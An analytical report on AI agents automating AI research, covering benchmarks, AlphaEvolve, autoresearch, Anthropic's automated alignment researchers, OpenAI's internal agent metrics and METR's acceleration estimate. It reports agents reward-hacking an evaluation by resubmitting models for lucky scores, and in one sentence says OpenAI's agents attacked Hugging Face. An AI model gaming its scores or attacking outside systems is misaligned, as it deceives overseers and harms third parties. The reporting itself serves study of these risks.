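A likely reason is that an agent can try a dozen standard improvements while an expert is still reading the code. Further progress depends on working out why earlier attempts fell short, which the expert can do better as they learn more about the problem during the day. Chan and colleagues found a similar weakness on MLE-bench, where agents did well when a familiar approach was enough but struggled to recover from mistakes. The agents' lead at two hours was therefore a poor guide to how they would perform on research projects, which usually take weeks.

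Agents from 2024 gained little from more time on MLE-bench. Extending GPT-4o's limit from 24 to 100 hours raised its medal rate from 8.7% to 11.8%. Newer agents make better use of long runs. PiEvolve, which mainly uses Gemini 3 Pro, won medals in 52.0% of attempts with 12 hours and 61.3% with 24. The agent in *ScienceFlow* (2026) had won medals in 35 of the 75 competitions after four hours and in 54 by the end, counting a competition if any of three runs won a medal.

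So agents no longer level off at two hours, at least with a suitable harness. Whether experts would still overtake an agent on the seven RE-Bench tasks is less certain, because none of these newer results includes people working under the same time limits. The growth in METR's time horizons since 2024 suggests that experts would now take much longer to overtake an agent, if they did at all. But progress on RE-Bench itself has been uneven. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that Gemini 3 Pro improved on its predecessors especially in the two environments named above, while its combined score stayed well below the company's alert threshold.

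### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic has repeated one small test with each new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

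If the original program takes an hour, Opus 4's version takes 20 minutes, the human's takes 15 minutes, and Mythos Preview's takes about 70 seconds. If the correctness checks are sound, humans no longer have an advantage after eight hours on this task. But a person with a week might make the program well over 4 times faster, and Anthropic doesn't say how long Claude worked.

The speed-up depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, so the figure of 52 doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast, as the company warns. If the starting code makes the chip wait for data after every step, for example, removing the waits could speed it up several times over. Specialists have presumably removed most such waste from the code for a large training run, where even a gain of a few per cent would be worth having. The rise from 3 to 52 is more informative than the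 figure of 52 alone because every model started from the same code.

### Why developers are running out of tests

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it said that all its evaluations of AI research ability were close to saturation, the point at which models score so near the top that a test can no longer tell them apart. The training-code task shows why that is a problem. Opus 4's result of 3 times was below the human mark of 4, so a company could argue that a model worse than a skilled person at such a basic job could not take over AI research. That argument no longer works for Mythos Preview, which is far above the mark. But a high score doesn't show that a model can take over AI research, because the task covers so little of that work.

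In the same month, Google published its finding that Gemini 3 Pro was well below the alert level. The two companies used different tests and thresholds, so comparing their findings gives little evidence of which model was better at research. "Near saturation" means that a model scored close to the maximum on a particular set of tests, and the same model would be further from the maximum on harder ones.

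Developers have instead turned to evidence from their own work, including OpenAI's success rates on real research tasks and Anthropic's polls of its staff. This evidence is more relevant but much harder for outsiders to check. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument, in its February risk report, that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it.

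METR still agreed with the conclusion, mainly because of evidence from after the model's release. METR's own evaluations had found the model incapable of such research in key domains, and there were no public reports of it automating any of them. A company has to decide whether a model is safe to release before this kind of evidence exists.

### The work that the tests leave out

In all these tests, the AI system works on a question that someone else chose. Kaggle supplies a problem and a measure of success, PaperBench supplies a finished paper whose authors already know what works, and KernelBench supplies a program to speed up. Anthropic says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgment about which goals to pursue.

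Chips are also scarcer at AI companies than in these tests. An MLE-bench agent has a machine to itself for a day, and PaperBench sets no limit on computing power. At an AI company, an experiment that occupies a thousand chips keeps someone else from using them, so a researcher has to judge whether the answer justifies their use. Early agents showed little sign of such judgment. Chan and colleagues found that the agents overloaded their machines and rarely considered how long their code would run. When given a second graphics chip, GPT-4o apparently never tried to use it.

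Feedback on these tests is also unusually quick. A model can time a new kernel within seconds and try again. The programs that PaperBench's agents submitted ran for 5.5 minutes on average. A large training run takes far longer, and a team can tolerate few mistakes. Even then, it may be unclear whether an idea worked, because a gain in a small model can disappear in a larger one.

Newer tests start from real research. *ARE-bench* (2026) uses researchers' sessions and workspaces. Anthropic ran a similar test on 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude in early 2026, all chosen because the researcher then took a detour. Each model received the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step was better than the human's. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time and Mythos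 Preview's 64% of the time.

Those percentages overstate how well the models choose, because the test includes only moments when the researcher's choice was known to be poor. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If poor and strong choices were equally common, Mythos Preview would beat the researchers in roughly 42% of cases, and in fewer if these researchers usually choose well. The improvement from one model to the next is still informative, although a judge from the same family of models may share their preferences.

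People disagree about how much this gap in judgment matters. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is the kind of work that models now do best. If so, the tests cover more of what drives progress than their narrow tasks suggest. But Anthropic also reports that its staff, working with these models, now come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue. Choosing well among ideas matters more when experiments are easier to run, and none of the tests with a fixed goal measures that skill.

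## Case reports of AI systems that carried out machine-learning research

Long before coding agents existed, computers were searching for better AI models using methods called AutoML, short for automated machine learning. One of these methods, neural architecture search, varies a model's design, trains each variant and keeps the best. If a library wants a model that predicts late returns, a programmer might list three model sizes and four training speeds, and the computer tries all twelve combinations. Larger searches use random variation or evolutionary algorithms to choose what to try (Kahn, 2026, *The Karpathy Loop*). None of these searches will correct wrong dates in the library's loan records unless someone has listed that as an option.

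A language model can propose arbitrary code, so nobody has to list the options in advance. It can clean the data, replace part of the training procedure or try an idea from a recent paper. The system still needs a way to tell whether a change helped. Most reports on such systems come from their developers, who chose which runs to describe, so the reports are better evidence of what the systems can do than of how often they succeed.

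### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a coding agent that improves programs by a process resembling natural selection. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the steps:

1. A person writes instructions, a simple starting program, and an evaluator, which is a program that scores solutions.
2. AlphaEvolve picks programs from its pool and puts them into a prompt.
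3. Google's Gemini models propose edits. The faster model, Flash, supplies many ideas, and the stronger one, Pro, supplies fewer but better ones.
4. The evaluator runs and scores each new program.
5. The best correct programs join the pool, and the cycle starts again.

The pool also keeps some variety, for example in program length and complexity. If only the top program survived, every later attempt would be a variation on it, and the search could get stuck.

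By May 2025, Google had used a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve in its data centres for over a year. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made an important kernel in Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It sped up a version of the FlashAttention kernel by up to 32.5%. According to Google DeepMind, kernel work that used to take experts weeks now takes days of automated experiments.

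The total saving is small because the kernel accounts for little of the training time. A kernel that runs 23% faster saves about 19% of its own running time, so a total saving of 1% implies that it took up about 5% of training time. Gemini models did help to train later Gemini models more efficiently, but a single saving of 1% is far from a self-sustaining process.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that engineers regularly used the system to design the company's next AI chips. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast store of data), work that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google, which sells access to AlphaEvolve, picked these examples as the most significant. The 2025 announcement reported that, on more than 50 open problems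 in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and improved on it 20% of the time.

These figures leave out the human work of setting up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics and found that they spent many months working out which constraints and rewards led to valid solutions.

### The AI Scientist and peer review

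The AI Scientist, built by the Japanese company Sakana AI, generates a research idea, writes and runs the experiments, and writes the paper. The second version, from 2025, no longer needs a human-written code template, and explores several branches of experiments before choosing which to continue. Sakana submitted three of the system's papers for blind review at a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

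Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that such a result is weak evidence of research ability. Another leading conference, NeurIPS, has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a repeat. Generating papers is also cheap, so a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. Sakana disclosed its two failures, but luck can still matter with three entries, since if a weak paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, there is a 49% chance that at least one of three will be accepted.

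Zochi, a system from the company Intology, met a higher standard in 2025, when the main conference of ACL, a leading venue for language research, accepted its paper. However, people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for language models. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with testing. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) places it among the systems that apply Schmidhuber's idea to "frozen" models, whose weights stay the same.

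The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a coding agent that edits the code of its own harness. For example, an agent whose editing tool can only replace whole files might write one that changes selected lines. The system tests each new agent on the coding benchmarks SWE-bench and Polyglot, and uses the scores to decide which agents to keep in a growing archive. Agents in the archive can produce further versions, so a design that isn't the best may still lead to a better one later.

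The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent modifies itself, but only the part that surrounds the model. The model itself and parts of the search procedure stay fixed. Better tools can help a model use abilities it already has, as the gains from new harnesses on Kaggle tasks also suggest, but they can't replace training a new model.

The Chinese company MiniMax reports a similar result in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). Its M2.7 model spent 100 rounds analysing failures and revising an internal programming harness without human help. Performance rose 30% on the company's own tests. One change added a check for whether the agent was stuck in a loop.

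### Autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a much simpler system. An agent changes the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the result improves, and repeats this all night (Karpathy, 2026). The human researcher writes the agent's instructions and does not edit the code.

Under a task description in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), the agent may edit only one file. It can't change the data, the time limit or the evaluation code, which keeps the results comparable. The score is bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen, and lower scores are better.

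Karpathy's agent ran 700 five-minute experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. These carried over to a somewhat larger model, and together they made its training 11% faster. Kahn points out that the agent wasn't improving itself, because the model it trained was much smaller and weaker than the one doing the research. The training program was only 630 lines long. Karpathy acknowledged that the code at leading AI companies is far more complex, but called the remaining problem "just engineering".

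Some critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML. He objected that older architecture search was useless by comparison, because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can search the internet. The results of *AutoScientists* (2026), in which a team of agents attempted the same kind of task, seem to partly support both sides. The agents kept 7 improvements from 75 experiments and lowered the score from 0.995 to 0.978. At least four of the seven only changed a number in the code. An older search could have made those changes if someone had listed the settings for it, which the agents didn't need.

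More than half of that gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. The model then got about twice as many updates in its five minutes. The best batch size for a short run may be wrong for a run of several weeks, so improvements found this way need testing at a larger scale.

Agents have also made progress on nanoGPT, another small training program by Karpathy that programmers compete to speed up. In 2025, researchers found that leading agents struggled to reproduce known improvements to it, even with detailed hints. In 2026, the company Prime Intellect reported that its agents had beaten the human baseline. The two projects set different tasks, so comparing their results doesn't measure how much agents improved between them.

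### A-Evolve-Training

Experiments on larger models take more computing power to repeat than five-minute experiments. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) tested an automated loop at Amazon for post-training, the further training that a model receives after its general training on text. They used a 30-billion-parameter version of Nvidia's Nemotron model and aimed to do well in a public competition on logic puzzles.

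In each of four rounds, eight identical agents started from the same training code, which people had prepared and checked. One agent reran the code unchanged to measure how much scores varied by chance. The other seven each explored a different kind of change, such as a new mix of data. Another agent then summarised the results, and a last one rewrote the plan for the next round. Shi and colleagues had first tried separate agents for data, training and evaluation, which passed unfinished work to each other. They attributed that design's failure to unnoticed differences that accumulated and made results hard to compare.

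The system had two scores to go by, an internal test and the competition's public leaderboard:

| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked 8th of about 4,000. In round 3, the system raised the internal score sharply, mainly by training on equation puzzles, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. For round 4, the new plan was therefore to try changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score.

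Shi and colleagues call this a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. That somewhat overstates its independence, since people had written rules that the agents couldn't change, and those rules already gave the leaderboard priority and told the system to watch the gap between the two scores. The system worked out for itself which changes had become misleading, which is useful but less than inventing a new standard. The leaderboard also guided the search, so the final 0.86 isn't an independent test. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the result comes from one campaign with one model. They have also run the system on models of 120 and 550 billion parameters, but without human results for comparison.

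*Sage-Evolve-Preview* (November 2026) describes a system that makes this kind of correction as part of its loop. When progress stalls, the system changes what it measures, in case the model can still improve in ways the old measure misses.

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 preprint by researchers in China, sorts self-improving AI into five levels. At the lowest level, people direct most of the development. Higher up, the system finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them, and at the top it improves the improvement process itself. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* notes that the preprint has not been peer-reviewed.

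Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, doubts that experiments like A-Evolve-Training show a convincing path to full recursive self-improvement. According to UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*, he argues that systems that improve through feedback have existed for decades. In his view, it would be far harder to build an AI that does its own research, develops its own training and hardware, and tests the results in the real world.

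Bentley's objection applies well to this case. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of research on robots, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that also revise the part that makes the improvements. A-Evolve-Training does this only to a small extent, by rewriting its search plan. The newly trained model doesn't become the researcher in the next round, and each round starts from the same base model. The feedback loop is an old idea, but it may now go further because its agents can do work that once required a team of engineers.

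### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has used AI agents to research alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. In an early project, the agents investigated whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports that two human researchers made modest progress in about a week, while the agents nearly solved the task as set in more than 800 hours of combined work.

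In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) extended this to ten problems, including deception, made-up claims and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the research literature, proposed training methods, tried them on small open models, and shared their results. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

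Three to five benchmarks measured each problem. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model whose score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 has achieved half of the possible improvement. The researchers combined these fractions across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies n fractions and takes the nth root, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on one benchmark and ignoring another. If a method achieves half the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 33%, but the geometric mean is zero.

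The top method for each of the ten problems also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the problems. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average.

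The comparison favored the agents, and Chen and colleagues say it isn't a direct one. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. The highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical random error of two points, the highest-scoring one would appear about five points better than it was. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities, so the agents had only a low score to beat. Researchers at leading AI companies might also have done better.

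Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $960, excluding chips. That is not much less than the $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time at $150 an hour. The agents' advantage is mainly that they can try far more ideas.

In another test, 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need such guidance for these problems. All the agents had read the same research literature, though, so the test doesn't show that they could do without human ideas.

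The team also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 was optimising for this audit, so the 65% score may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere.

A monitor detected cheating, a form of reward hacking, in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as best came from cheating, but they warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

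### Research questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research without an automatic score. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data fed to a model for tables has changed in character. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and extra money for chips. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for the conference.

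The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Humans only fixed a bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day, asked for clearer writing and handled logistics. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods but settled on the first after five hours. The other tested a few possible signals, found nothing and concluded that no useful signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

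The agents could have known that their papers were poor. They had access to AI reviewers, and their own review agent never recommended acceptance. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than rethinking the research. The AI reviews also listed many of the faults that the human experts found most serious, but buried them among minor ones.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own approach, but the faults they describe are severe enough that bias is unlikely to explain both rejections. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had similar problems, so the harness probably wasn't the main cause. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which may do better.

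### How much a cheap, reliable score explains

Claude Opus 4.8 did the research in both Anthropic's ten-problem study and the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, so a difference in models can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed. The tasks differed in several ways, most clearly in how the agents learned whether they were making progress.

| Case | Time per attempt | Attempts | Judge of success |
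|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | 5 minutes | 700 | Prediction of unseen text |
| Chen and colleagues | About 30 minutes of training | About 150 per problem | Three to five benchmarks |
| Shi and colleagues | Hours or days | 8 in each of 4 rounds | Internal test and public leaderboard |
| Kirgis and colleagues | 6 days | 1 per question | Experts, after the work ended |

When attempts are quick, an agent can succeed with mediocre judgment. Karpathy's agent kept fewer than 3% of its changes, which was workable because each attempt took five minutes. If each attempt took two weeks, 700 of them in a row would take 27 years. An agent would then need to judge in advance which few ideas were worth trying, and Kirgis and colleagues found that kind of judgment lacking.

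A score that is easy to compute is only useful if it tracks the real goal. Amazon's system could have kept raising its internal score without any real gain if people hadn't also given it the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues found that improvements from optimising for a single benchmark didn't carry over to others. AI reviewers might one day provide a score for open-ended research, and developers could then train models against it. But the reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment reviewed only bad papers, so their rejections don't show that they could recognise a good one.

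People supplied the score in every successful case, and often the starting code and the rules too. How far these successes extend to AI development as a whole depends on how much of that work has a usable score. If Anthropic is right that most progress comes from scaling models up and fixing what breaks, a large share of the work has one. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress depends on open-ended research instead.

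## Measurements of AI-assisted research inside the AI companies

AI companies know what their researchers ask agents to do, how often the agents succeed, and how capable their unreleased models are. Outsiders can't get this evidence from experiments, but OpenAI and Anthropic published some of it in 2026. Both companies sell the agents they describe, and both have called for new rules or restraint in AI development, so evidence that agents have a large effect on research would help their sales and their policy arguments.

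### Agent hours at OpenAI

OpenAI measures agent use in agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of running time. In September 2026, it reported that its research organisation had used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August. Until June, the agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. By October, researchers were running 5.7 agent-workdays each per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). For someone who works five days a week, that is about eight agent-workdays per day at work. OpenAI's two reports use different denominators, so the 3.1 and 8 figures are only roughly comparable.

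The August figure counts agents' running time, although *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as more than three days of "research output" for each human day. An agent that runs all night and produces nothing useful therefore adds more to the total than one that solves the problem in ten minutes.

Spending on agents rose too. The amounts below are what a researcher's daily use would have cost at the prices OpenAI charges customers, so the company's own costs are presumably lower.

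| Researcher | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over 10% ran at least 16, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that agents' output for the typical research employee has risen 124-fold since December. The increase is so large partly because the typical employee barely used agents in December.

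Some of OpenAI's less precise evidence better shows whether the agents help. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the traffic. Researchers evidently get useful answers from agents, at least when something in the company's infrastructure breaks.

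OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The headcount answer implies that 60 people with agents can do about as much as 100 without. If output is proportional to headcount, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. If output is instead proportional to computing power, the second answer implies a factor of about 1.4. The trades were hypothetical, but the answers suggest a much smaller gain than the growth in agent hours does.

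In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024.

### Which research tasks the agents finish

OpenAI says the "automated research intern" it announced in September can do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but the success rates it highlights are for shorter tasks. In November, OpenAI reported that from March to October, agents' success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. An agent that completes a third of day-long tasks without help can still be useful, but someone has to check which ones it got right.

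In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

For the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If many of those were failures, the published success rates are too high.

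The November report also gives success rates for particular kinds of work:

| Task | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running finished models) and serving them to users | 25% |

The low figures for code are surprising because benchmarks suggest models are best at coding. Serving a model to millions of users requires coordinating many chips through the company's own software, which probably resembles public code less than a typical benchmark task does. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives broader averages for August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Some work that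 appeared finished also contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

OpenAI warns that researchers changed which tasks they delegated, so better models may not explain the whole improvement. If half of the delegated tasks are monitoring and half are serving code, agents succeed 52% of the time at the rates in the table. If monitoring grows to 80% of the tasks, the success rate rises to 68% even though the agents are no better. Changes in delegation can also hide improvement, because people who trust an agent more may give it harder work. OpenAI would need to give old and new models the same set of tasks to separate these effects.

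### Who had the ideas

OpenAI also asked researchers where the central ideas for its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers in charge of pre-training (the first, general stage of training) credited people with every idea they named, and said models helped implement those ideas.

Pre-training researchers gave different answers about GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. They described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights. Another came up with the main idea but said it began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models, as Infobae reports.

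These are recollections, and it is hard to divide credit for an idea that emerges in a conversation. But they fit the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents did all the engineering but made poor decisions about which ideas to pursue. OpenAI's staff still think they are better than the agents at choosing research directions and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One pre-training researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

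Documented human workweeks on safety and alignment at OpenAI also rose 77% from January to September, through hiring and transfers. Growth was faster after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's research priorities were therefore changing along with its tools during the period it measured.

### Code shares and Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in 2026 that AI generates half of Google's new code.

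Neither share measures how much more work gets done. If programmers used to write 100 lines a day and now write 20 while AI writes 80, AI's share is 80% but the total hasn't changed. If they still write 100 and AI adds 400, AI's share is also 80%, but the total is five times as large.

Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, according to Kwa (2026). But coding is only part of research, and Demirer and colleagues found that GitHub developers' lines of code grew far more than their number of releases. Kwa still infers from economic models that coding agents more than doubled how much an Anthropic researcher gets done, though some of his colleagues at METR dispute this.

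In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share was under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. "Leads" corresponds to level 4 on Epoch's scale, where AI does most of a task and a person supervises. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Models may overrate work done by similar models, but that bias would have to grow quickly to produce a rise from under 1% to 26%.

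If the 26% is a share of working time and the tasks Claude leads take people no time, research would be 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. In practice, people spend time supervising those tasks, so the speed-up from them would be smaller. Any speed-up beyond 1.35 times has to come from tasks on which Claude only assists.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, extrapolated the index and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year (quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). But six months of growth is a short period to extrapolate from. Agents presumably took over the easiest tasks first, and OpenAI's success rates show that other tasks can be much harder.

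### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and saw data on unreleased models, computing power, headcount, code and spending on agents. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

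Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The team still had some uncertainty and disagreement.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model so that people can compare models even after the older benchmarks become too easy. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also notes that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports.

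The estimate depends on choices that the confidence interval doesn't fully reflect. With other reasonable methods of analysis, METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny describes two explanations from METR for this lower figure. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make recent growth look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so that adding the others' scores distorts the comparison.

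METR gives further reasons why it may have overestimated the acceleration. The index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates have risen again recently and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

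### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Anthropic's training compute was already growing before October 2025, so the earlier trend includes the effect of that growth. More compute could explain the acceleration only if compute had grown faster than before. For example, if a company triples its training compute every year and gains 10 points a year, the next tripling should bring roughly another 10 points, not 19. According to METR's summary, METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute in many areas of its work and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

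Even if training compute is ruled out, the acceleration may have causes other than AI, such as better research methods or better organisation within the company. METR thinks that such causes played a large role in late 2025. For October 2026, it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain.

On the simplest reading, the 80% applies to the extra speed. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI contributes 0.8 of the increase and other causes contribute 0.2. Without the additional AI help, Anthropic would be moving 1.2 times as fast as before, so that help would have multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2 / 1.2).

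Anthropic's staff told METR that models speed up research mainly by helping people rather than through fully autonomous work. METR saw signs, however, that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

### How staff can report twelve times and the company two

Anthropic employees reported much larger gains in informal Slack polls. Those who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice the figure staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers.

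An employee can sincerely answer 12 in the poll while the company improves its models only twice as fast, because the two numbers measure different things. The poll compares work with AI to work without it. METR compares the current pace to the pace in 2024 and 2025, when Anthropic's researchers were already using weaker models. If AI made research 1.2 times as fast then and makes it 2.4 times as fast now, METR's method gives a factor of 2, assuming nothing else changed the pace.

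Employees may also be thinking mainly of tasks where AI helps a lot. If AI makes 55% of a project 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project becomes about twice as fast. Technical workers surveyed by METR also reported larger gains in speed than in the value of their work.

A shortage of chips can hold back an AI company even when every employee works faster. In August, OpenAI researchers readily found uses for spare chips. After new security rules restricted work on Astra, the computing power allocated to that class of models in the affected reinforcement-learning work fell by 59.2% in a week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the decline. If chips are this much in demand, a researcher who writes an experiment in one hour instead of twelve may just wait longer to run it.

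Research also tends to get harder as people use up the easier ideas, so a company needs more effort just to keep its previous pace. Because of these diminishing returns and the importance of compute, METR had expected a marked acceleration to require a remarkable increase in other inputs.

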